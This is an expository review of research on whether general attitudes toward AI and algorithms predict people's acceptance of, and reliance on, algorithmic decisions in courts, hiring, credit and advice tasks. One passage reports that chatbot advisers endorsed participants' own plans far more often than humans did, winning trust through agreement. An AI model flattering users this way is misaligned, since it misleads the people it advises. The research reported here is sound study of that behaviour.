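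These results may conflict because trust in an institution can either raise or lower support for its use of algorithms. A person who trusts the courts has reason to trust software that a court chooses, but less reason to want software in place of a judge. Someone who thinks judges are biased might welcome a machine for that reason, but suspect that the same judges will control it. These effects could cancel out in a survey that asks only about legal AI in general. Predictive policing software guides officers instead of replacing them, so trusting the police gives people little reason to oppose it.

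Measuring trust in government as a whole may hide these effects. Wenzelburger and colleagues combined trust in the police with trust in parliament, so a participant who trusted the police but not parliament would have had an intermediate score. They did not vary who would run the system. People who trust institutions may also be more agreeable, optimistic or inclined to give high ratings, and any of these could explain some of the association.

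### How many errors will people tolerate?

Performance should matter more when a question is about mistakes. In Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner's *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms* (2021), interviewers asked 3,086 people from a representative German household panel how many mistakes they expected a decision system to make and how many they would accept. All participants answered about credit scoring. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to answer about either computer programs or human experts that assess job applicants, offenders and people's health behaviour.

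People expected algorithms to make about 20 to 30 errors in every 100 decisions but would accept only 5 to 7. They held human experts to much the same standard. An acceptable error rate is a condition for approval in principle, and people may give an ideal figure when an interviewer asks. In practice, Germans live with a credit agency that makes errors more often than they say is acceptable.

Most people also misjudged how accurate the systems are. About 46% overestimated the accuracy of credit scoring, and 61% that of COMPAS, an American program that predicts reoffending. Those who overestimated accuracy were more likely to have completed college. Education may therefore make some people more favourable to algorithms by leading them to overestimate how accurate algorithms are.

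A standard of 6 errors in 100 is also less strict than it sounds when few people default. About 21 of every 1,000 people in Germany default on credit in a year. At the average error rates that participants accepted, a system would correctly flag 20 of them and wrongly flag 58 of the 979 people who would have paid, so about three quarters of those flagged would be reliable borrowers. Participants considered each error rate separately, and few would have worked this out. Someone who accepts the error rate in a survey could reasonably object after learning how many rejected applicants would have repaid.

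The number of errors people expected was the best predictor of the number they accepted, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.43. Question order may explain some of this association, because people always estimated the number of errors first and could use that estimate as a starting point.

Personal circumstances had smaller effects. People who had been unemployed in the previous ten years were more tolerant of programs that judge an unsuitable applicant suitable (a standardised coefficient of 0.15), an error that could get them a job. They weren't more tolerant of human recruiters who made the same error. Older people were less tolerant of programs that overlook suitable applicants (−0.15), and people with higher incomes were slightly less tolerant of errors in credit scoring. Risk preference had no detectable relation to the errors people accepted. The survey didn't measure attitudes toward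 AI or trust in the credit agency, so it can't show whether expected performance is a better predictor than either.

In *Factors Influencing Trust in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Marmolejo-Ramos, Marrone and colleagues studied 1,921 people in 20 countries and found that those with greater statistical literacy trusted algorithms less in high-stakes decisions, but more in low-stakes decisions where the algorithm was familiar. A single correlation between literacy and trust across both kinds of decision could therefore be close to zero even if literacy was related to trust in each.

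### Choosing between a judge and an algorithm

A conjoint experiment can show how people weigh a system's performance against their preference for a human. Participants choose between two options that differ in several ways at once, much as a buyer might compare two cars on price, size and fuel use. In Bansak and Paulson's *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* (2024), about 9,000 Americans each compared ten pairs of decision-makers. Half of the design concerned whether to hold defendants in jail before trial, and the other half concerned bank loans. An invented pair for the first scenario might look like this:

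| | Judge | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Released defendants who commit a crime | 31% | 24% |
| Low-risk White defendants held in jail | 18% | 26% |
| Low-risk minority defendants held in jail | 22% | 35% |

One choice reveals little about a participant's reasons, since someone who picks the judge here might prefer humans or care most about the lower rates of wrongful detention. But a computer draws each figure independently at random, so over thousands of pairs, algorithms with low crime rates have the same average detention rates as algorithms with high ones. Researchers can then estimate each feature's effect by comparing how often people choose decision-makers with different values of it. Some groups compared two judges or two algorithms, and about 3,000 people compared a judge with an algorithm.

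Participants who compared a human with an algorithm chose the human more often, even though both sets of figures came from the same ranges. The gap was 7.6 percentage points for pretrial release (about 53.8% against 46.2%) and 4.3 points for loans. These results measure preference between a human and an algorithm, and show a mild preference for the human.

Performance had a much larger effect than whether the decision-maker was an algorithm. Each extra percentage point of crime among released defendants lowered a decision-maker's chance of being chosen by 1.1 points, so going from 10% to 50%, the lowest and highest figures in the experiment, lowered it by about 44 points. Bansak and Paulson calculate that the algorithm would win a majority if the crime rate among defendants it released were 8 points lower than the judge's. On a simple linear model, about half that gap would be enough, because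 each point of support the algorithm gains is one the judge loses.

Performance mattered a lot here but little in the German policing survey, probably mainly because participants could compare two decision-makers side by side. Few people know whether a 24% crime rate is good, but anyone can see that it is better than 31%. For loans, default rates ranged only from 0% to 10%, and each extra point lowered the chance of being chosen by 4.3 points, about four times the effect of an extra point of crime. Over the full range, the effect was 43 points, almost the same as for crime. This suggests that participants judged each figure by where it fell among those they had seen, although loans and crime differ in other ways too.

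The experiment is a poor guide to how much performance matters in practice, because real agencies seldom publish the error rates of their software beside those of their staff, and a fourfold difference would be unusual. The results show that people will choose a better algorithm over a worse human when they have clear figures and believe them.

Participants' choices also differed from their stated principles. When asked directly, 26% of participants in the pretrial scenario said equal error rates for White and minority defendants were the most important goal. Yet the gap between the two groups' error rates had the weakest effect on choices, even among people who had ranked equal rates first. Participants valued eliminating a 20-point gap about as much as cutting both groups' rates by 3 points. They had to calculate the gap themselves because the table didn't show it, but people with more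 education and those who spent longer on the survey gave it no more weight.

Attitudes affected choices too, and specific beliefs mattered more than general ones. After the ten comparisons, participants said whether judges or algorithms do better in the real world at keeping crime low and at treating groups equally. Participants who thought algorithms were better at both chose the algorithm 56% of the time, compared with 37% for those who thought judges were better at both. This 19-point difference is about as large as the effect of lowering the algorithm's crime rate by 17 points.

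General optimism or pessimism about AI had a much weaker association with choices than specific beliefs did. Republicans preferred the judge by 12.7 points and Democrats by 4.5, and Bansak and Paulson report a similar gap between pessimists and optimists. A gap of 8 points means that two groups differed by only about 4 points in how often they chose the algorithm. The comparison with specific beliefs is rough because the figures for those beliefs leave out people who thought algorithms were better at one task and judges at the other. Participants also answered the belief questions after making their choices, so some may have given answers that justified what they had just chosen.

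The experiment didn't measure trust in courts or banks, or how much the issue mattered to each participant. It did vary whether a university or a private company had developed the algorithm, but this made little difference. This suggests that people who were shown performance figures paid little attention to where the algorithm came from. The comparison doesn't test trust in the organisation using the software, because the same court could buy from either developer.

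Participants were choosing who or what should decide other people's cases. A recruiter in a simulated hiring task selects a candidate and can ignore the machine's recommendation, so the task measures reliance. None of the surveys of courts, hiring and public services described here recorded what people did with a recommendation after receiving it.

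## Do attitudes change what people do with a machine's advice?

Few experiments on reliance have also measured people's general attitudes toward AI. Many more have measured trust, which researchers sometimes confuse with reliance. Scharowski (2024), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and criticises research that defines trust as the percentage of a machine's predictions that people follow. A busy employee may follow a system they distrust, and that definition would count this as trust.

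Following more advice is an improvement only if the advice is good. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore distinguishes reliance from appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A favourable attitude could affect either reliance or appropriate reliance.

### Judging faces with unreliable guidance

Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, tested both possibilities with 295 people recruited online. Each participant looked at 80 faces, half real and half computer-generated, and decided which were real. A prediction appeared beside every face. Some participants read that the predictions came from AI, and others read that they came from humans. The researchers had in fact made up all the predictions, and half were wrong. Participants completed the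 GAAIS after the task.

The table shows how many predictions participants agreed with. The last row shows the agreement expected if people ignored the predictions and classified 67% of faces correctly, Pearson and colleagues' baseline for people without guidance.

| Guidance | Agreed with correct predictions (of 40) | Agreed with wrong predictions (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| From AI | 30.5 | 17.9 |
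| From humans | 30.2 | 16.7 |
| Ignored | 26.8 | 13.2 |

The supposed source of the guidance made no significant difference. Pearson and colleagues conclude that participants used the guidance strategically, because they agreed with it more often when it was correct. But people who ignored it would also agree with it more often when it was correct, since anyone who can recognise most real faces will usually agree with a correct prediction. Compared with the last row, the guidance added about four agreements in each column, so it seems to have influenced people about equally whether it was right or wrong.

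Signal detection theory offers a way to separate how well people distinguish good guidance from bad and how readily they follow guidance of any kind. It uses two measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here H is the share of correct predictions that a participant agreed with, F is the share of wrong ones, and z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. Discriminability, d′, is 0 for someone who agrees with wrong predictions as often as with correct ones. Response bias, c, is 0 for someone who agrees with half the predictions overall, and negative for someone who agrees with more than half. In the AI group, H was 76% and F was 45%, which gives:

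d′ = 0.71 − (−0.13) = 0.84

c = −(0.71 − 0.13) / 2 = −0.29

Pearson and colleagues describe the measures differently. They define d′ as the ability to tell real faces from synthetic ones and c as a tendency to answer "real". But they counted a hit when a participant classified a face correctly with correct guidance, and a false alarm when a participant classified one incorrectly with wrong guidance. With only two possible answers, the participant agreed with the guidance in both cases. The published averages for the AI group, 0.87 for d′ and −0.32 for c, are also close to the figures calculated here from agreement with the guidance.

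### More reliance, better reliance or worse accuracy?

GAAIS scores did not predict c, so people with favourable attitudes were not detectably readier to follow the guidance. Only the negative subscale, where a high score means few worries, significantly predicted d′. Each extra point on it was associated with a 0.15 drop in d′ (p = 0.004). The drop was 0.19 per point among people with AI guidance (p = 0.008) and was not significant among those with human guidance.

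For an average person in the AI group, a drop of 0.19 with no change in c means agreeing with about 1.2 fewer of the 40 correct predictions and 1.5 more of the 40 wrong ones, and so misclassifying two or three more of the 80 faces. People with a more favourable attitude therefore agreed with the AI about as often as others, but were slightly worse at choosing when to agree and slightly less accurate.

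It is less clear that the attitude caused the worse choices. Someone who ignored the guidance and classified 67% of the faces correctly would have a d′ of 0.88, almost the same as the sample's average of 0.90. A low d′ can therefore mean that a person is bad at judging faces rather than guidance. To distinguish the two, the experiment would have needed to ask participants for an answer before showing them each prediction.

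The influence could also run the other way, because participants completed the questionnaire after the task. Those who were good at spotting synthetic faces would have seen the supposed AI make many mistakes, and could have become more worried about AI before completing the GAAIS. One item on its negative subscale is about AI making many errors. This would explain why the association was significant only in the group with AI guidance, although the two groups may not really differ. If both groups contributed equally to the overall coefficient of −0.15, the coefficient for human guidance would be about −0.11.

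A tendency to trust other people did predict c. Each extra point on a four-item scale lowered c by 0.05, equivalent to agreeing with about 1.4 more of the 80 predictions. Pearson and colleagues interpret this to mean that trusting people were more inclined to think a face was real. By their definitions, though, it means that trusting people were slightly more inclined to follow guidance.

Participants reported their own reliance inaccurately. Those who said they always used the guidance agreed with an average of 49.7 of its 80 predictions, compared with 43.5 for those who said they hadn't used it. A survey question about reliance on AI is therefore a weak substitute for observing what people do.

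### Correcting a biased hiring algorithm

In the hiring experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, participants saw eight applicants for a management job and eight for a software job, each with a suitability score from 0 to 100 that a hiring algorithm had supposedly calculated. Participants could edit the scores, and then said whether they were satisfied with the algorithm's two finalists. For half the participants, the algorithm scored Turkish applicants about 10 points lower than equally qualified Germans and never selected them as finalists.

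Participants edited the biased scores more than the unbiased ones, by about 0.18 standard deviations. Their edits narrowed the 10-point gap between matched German and Turkish applicants by roughly 6 points on average, leaving a penalty of about 4 points. Participants were dissatisfied with the finalists in 60% of cases when the algorithm was biased and in 50% when it was not.

Only 54 of the 130 people who worked with the biased algorithm said afterwards that it had favoured Germans. According to the paper's abstract, relying less on the algorithm led people to notice the bias, but how much people edited its scores didn't predict whether they noticed for either job. People who were dissatisfied with the finalists were more likely to notice. For the management job, 52% of them reported the bias, compared with 23% of satisfied participants. Some people evidently corrected individual scores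 without concluding that the algorithm was unfair, so they relied on it less but kept a good opinion of it.

Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach tested whether attitudes toward the applicants predicted editing, but not whether ATAS scores did. People with warmer feelings toward Turkish people edited the management scores more. The correlation was weak (about 0.16) and the only significant one of six, so it could easily be due to chance. But it points to a gap in research on reliance, because whether a recruiter overrules an algorithm may depend on what they think of the people it scores, which a questionnaire about AI would not measure.

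### How closely does reliance follow trust?

Trust in a particular system is more specific than the attitudes the GAAIS measures, so it should better predict whether people depend on that system, meaning that they use it or do what it recommends. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) collected correlations between trust in an automated system and dependence on it. The average across 14 articles was 0.15, which means trust explained about 2% of the variance in dependence. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, but the lowest came from 18 people and the highest from six, so much of that range may be noise.

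*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), the published version of the review, found that higher reliability raised trust ratings about twice as fast as it raised dependence. People's behaviour can change less than their opinion of a system because behaviour also depends on the alternatives. In Patton's own experiments, people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in themselves. For example, someone who rates a system 7 out of 10 has a reason to use it if they rate their own ability at 4, but not if they rate it at 9.

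A general attitude toward AI might predict little about whether people rely on its advice. In Liu and Moore's experiments, hopes for AI correlated with trust in a verdict at about 0.20 on average. If a general attitude affected reliance only through trust in the system, and trust correlated with reliance at 0.15, the attitude would correlate with reliance at about 0.03 (0.20 × 0.15).

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) reports much larger correlations. Participants each solved 30 problems, which were diagnoses for a group of doctors and science questions for everyone else. For each problem, they answered, saw an AI's answer, gave a final answer and learned who was right. Then they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. These ratings correlated at 0.80 to 0.95 with the chance that participants switched to the AI's answer when it disagreed with their first answer on the next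 problem.

Those correlations are between trust levels and average switching rates, because the researchers grouped the answers by trust rating first. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual decisions. Suppose the switching rate rises in a straight line from 25% at a trust of 0 to 75% at a trust of 10. The correlation between trust levels and switching rates would be 1. But if the trust ratings had a standard deviation of 2.5, the correlation between trust and individual decisions to switch would be only about 0.25.

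The doctors' results show that a weak relationship of this kind can still have serious consequences. They accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% otherwise. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise, so neither high nor low trust was better for every patient. Srinivasan and Thomason also cite earlier studies in which a person's general propensity to trust did not predict reliance. Trust that changes from one problem to the next seems to predict behaviour better than a lasting disposition does.

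Combining different conditions can also produce a misleading correlation. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people checked facts with an AI's help, and trust in the AI correlated at 0.43 with agreeing with its advice. But within each of the three groups, which received different kinds of explanation, people who trusted the AI more tended to agree with it slightly less (correlations of −0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). Both results can be true only if the groups with more trust also agreed with the AI much more often. The explanations could have caused this by raising both trust and agreement.

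Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had people decide how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Some first discussed the decision with a chatbot, some with another participant and some with nobody. Those who talked to the chatbot rated their adviser much more trustworthy than those who talked to a person (d = 0.92), but their donations did not differ significantly. Average donations were £25.80 after advice from the chatbot, £28.30 after advice from a person and £30.40 without advice.

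This is a weaker test of trust than it appears because chatbots and humans gave such similar advice. When advisers named an amount, chatbots suggested about £37 on average and humans about £36, so people who followed either completely would have given much the same. Chatbots also endorsed the participant's own plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and agreement can win people's trust without giving them a reason to change their minds.

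A trait can even be linked to a more positive attitude toward AI but less reliance on it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had chatbots argue for right or wrong answers to reasoning questions. People with a high need for cognition were best able to resist the chatbots, yet earlier research on British and Arab participants linked the same trait to greater acceptance of AI. People who enjoy thinking hard may like AI as a technology and still insist on checking its arguments.

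### Four explanations for a correlation

Where attitude and acceptance correlate, attitude may be the cause, but there are at least three other explanations. Experience with a machine's decisions may shape people's attitudes. Something else, such as trust in institutions, may influence both. Or the two questionnaires may measure nearly the same thing. The table lists evidence that would help to distinguish these explanations.

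| Explanation | What one would expect to find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude influences acceptance | Changing people's attitudes changes what they accept later | Attitudes change but acceptance doesn't |
| Experience influences attitude | People randomly assigned to a worse system have less favourable attitudes afterwards | Attitudes stay the same after very different experiences |
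| Trust in institutions influences both | No correlation among people with equal trust in institutions | A correlation that remains when researchers measure that trust accurately |
| The questions overlap | A weaker correlation without the similar items, or with behaviour as the outcome | An equally strong correlation with behaviour |

More than one explanation can be right. A person who likes AI may accept its decision, have a good experience and like AI more, while part of the measured correlation comes from similarly worded questions.

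### Similar questions and their order

Overlap between the attitude questions and the outcome measure probably explains much of the strongest correlations, such as the one Fujita and Watamura found between expectations of AI in law and preferring it as a judge. In Liu and Moore's experiments, attitudes predicted trust in a verdict better than they predicted willingness to act on it, and GAAIS scores did not predict how readily Pearson and colleagues' participants followed guidance. The correlation tends to shrink as the outcome becomes less like the questionnaire.

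However, a causal influence that weakens at each step from attitude to behaviour would produce the same pattern. Researchers could distinguish this from overlap by keeping the outcome the same and changing only the questionnaire. Two versions of a scale might cover the same beliefs about AI, but only one would include items about trusting or using it. If only that version predicted acceptance, the overlapping items would be responsible.

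The order of the questions also matters. If the attitude questionnaire comes first, people may make their later answers consistent with it. If it comes last, they may be reporting their reaction to the task, as Pearson and colleagues' participants may have done. Researchers can randomise the order and compare the correlation in the two halves of the sample. They can also measure attitudes weeks in advance, before participants see the task.

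Measuring attitudes in advance would lose little accuracy. After correction for measurement error, ATTARI-12 scores a month apart correlated at about 0.89. If the only attitude that matters is the one a person has when deciding, an attitude score that correlated at 0.20 with acceptance on the same day should still correlate at about 0.18 with acceptance a month later. A much larger drop would suggest that answering both questionnaires in one sitting had inflated the same-day correlation.

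### Could trust in institutions explain both?

Suppose trust in institutions correlates at 0.5 with attitudes toward AI and at 0.5 with accepting a court's software. Attitude and acceptance would then correlate at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 even if neither had any effect on the other. Researchers usually deal with this by holding trust constant, using the partial correlation:

partial r = (r of attitude with acceptance − r of attitude with trust × r of acceptance with trust) / √((1 − (r of attitude with trust)²) × (1 − (r of acceptance with trust)²))

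With these numbers the numerator is 0.25 − 0.25, so the partial correlation is zero, as it should be. But this works only if trust is measured accurately. With a reliability of 0.7, random error reduces each observed correlation with trust from 0.5 to about 0.42. The partial correlation is then (0.25 − 0.175) / (1 − 0.175), or about 0.09. That would be statistically significant in a large survey, and researchers could wrongly conclude that attitude has its own effect.

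Wenzelburger and colleagues accounted for institutional trust in their German survey, and technophobia was still the best predictor of support for both systems. The association was strong enough to be good evidence that institutional trust does not fully explain it. But the questions about technophobia and support were worded similarly, so the two measures may still overlap.

Another possible common cause is a habit of giving high ratings, which can affect answers to any two questionnaires but should affect behaviour less. Researchers could test for it by asking about an unrelated subject, such as a new sports stadium. If people who like AI also rate the stadium highly, part of the correlation reflects how they use rating scales.

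### Does experience change attitudes?

The hiring experiment tests this directly, because participants were randomly assigned to work with the biased algorithm. Those who did rated it 0.56 standard deviations less objective and 0.40 less fair than the other group rated theirs. But their beliefs about the objectivity of algorithms in general, measured with the ATAS, were only 0.18 standard deviations lower, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.141). With 260 participants, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a very small improvement to a drop of about 0.4 standard deviations. One bad experience in a 15-minute study affected opinions of that algorithm more than opinions of algorithms as a whole.

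Experience can change behaviour only if people learn whether the advice was right. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants had five conversations with an AI assistant about reasoning questions. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48% respectively. Participants mostly began with high trust and lost it when they saw mistakes.

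A good record helped a simple hint, such as "the correct answer is A", about as much as it helped a conversation. Participants may therefore have learned whether to follow this source without forming a richer opinion of it.

Many people judged by machines receive no such feedback. If software rules against Petra over the red-light collision, she learns the result but not whether a careful judge would have agreed. A rejected job applicant never finds out how well they would have done the job. These people's attitudes may still change, but in response to the outcome or how the organisation treated them. We can't expect experience with accurate systems to make them more favourable to those systems unless someone shows them that the systems are accurate.

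### Does changing an attitude change acceptance?

The most direct evidence that attitudes affect acceptance would come from experiments that change attitudes and then measure acceptance, but attitudes toward algorithms are difficult to change. In October 2019, researchers tried to change the attitudes of 386 American Instagram users by combining algorithmic literacy (knowledge of how algorithms work and what they are for) with personal experience. Half the participants saw an infographic about social media algorithms, and the other half saw one about social media trends. Half of each group then looked up the interests Instagram had assigned them for advertising, while the rest described posts on the app's Explore page.

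Participants answered nine questions about algorithms before and after, on a scale from 0 to 6. The average score was 3.11 before and 3.10 afterwards. Neither the information nor the experience had a significant effect, nor did their combination in the sample as a whole. The published standard deviations imply that scores before and after correlated at about 0.83, close to the maximum possible given the questionnaire's reliability, so hardly anyone's position relative to others had changed.

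The combination did affect people who were very comfortable with technology. After seeing the infographic about algorithms, they became less favourable if they then looked up their advertising interests and more favourable if they did not, though the changes were less than half a point. People who were satisfied with the interests Instagram had listed for them also became more favourable than those who weren't. That fits the idea that experience shapes attitudes, but the researchers could not assign people to be satisfied, and the experiment did not measure whether anyone accepted an algorithm's decision afterwards.

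An experiment that measured acceptance would have to be large. If a leaflet improved attitudes by 0.3 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of attitude raised acceptance by 0.2 standard deviations, acceptance would rise by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 standard deviations. The experiment would need about 8,700 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that. Even a clear result would be hard to interpret, because a leaflet that explains how a court's software works could directly make people more willing to accept its rulings, whether or not it changed their attitudes toward AI.

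Changing the situation is easier than changing attitudes. Srinivasan and Thomason reduced mistaken reliance in two ways, neither of which required people to think less of AI beforehand. When people's trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10, they had to wait ten seconds before giving a final answer. The researchers also had the AI give reasons why it might be wrong when trust was high, which made people less likely to accept its mistakes.

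### Following the same people over time

Longitudinal studies, which question the same people repeatedly, could show whether attitudes change before acceptance or after it. A common approach estimates two equations together:

later acceptance = b × earlier attitude + m × earlier acceptance

later attitude = e × earlier acceptance + n × earlier attitude

If attitude influences acceptance, b should be above zero, because people with favourable attitudes should become more accepting than others who were equally accepting at the start. If accepting decisions improves attitudes, e should be above zero, and both effects can occur at once.

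Studies of change over time have mostly measured attitudes without also measuring acceptance. Stein and colleagues repeated the ATTARI-12 after a month but did not measure acceptance. Pew's surveys show how national opinion has changed since 2021, but they can't show whether the people who became more worried about AI also began to reject its decisions.

In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment, each trust rating came before the decision it predicted, on a scale of minutes, but the two could still have a common cause. A participant who found the questions hard might report high trust in the AI throughout and also switch to its answers often, without either affecting the other. The same problem arises in studies that last for years, because trust in institutions and other stable differences between people can make b positive even when attitude has no effect.

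To avoid this, researchers can compare each person with their own average. They can then test whether someone like Jonas is more likely to accept a machine's decision after a month in which he viewed AI more favourably than usual. This requires at least three rounds of questions and attitudes that change measurably between rounds. The effects of stable attitudes are therefore hard to study this way, even though stability makes attitude scores useful for prediction.
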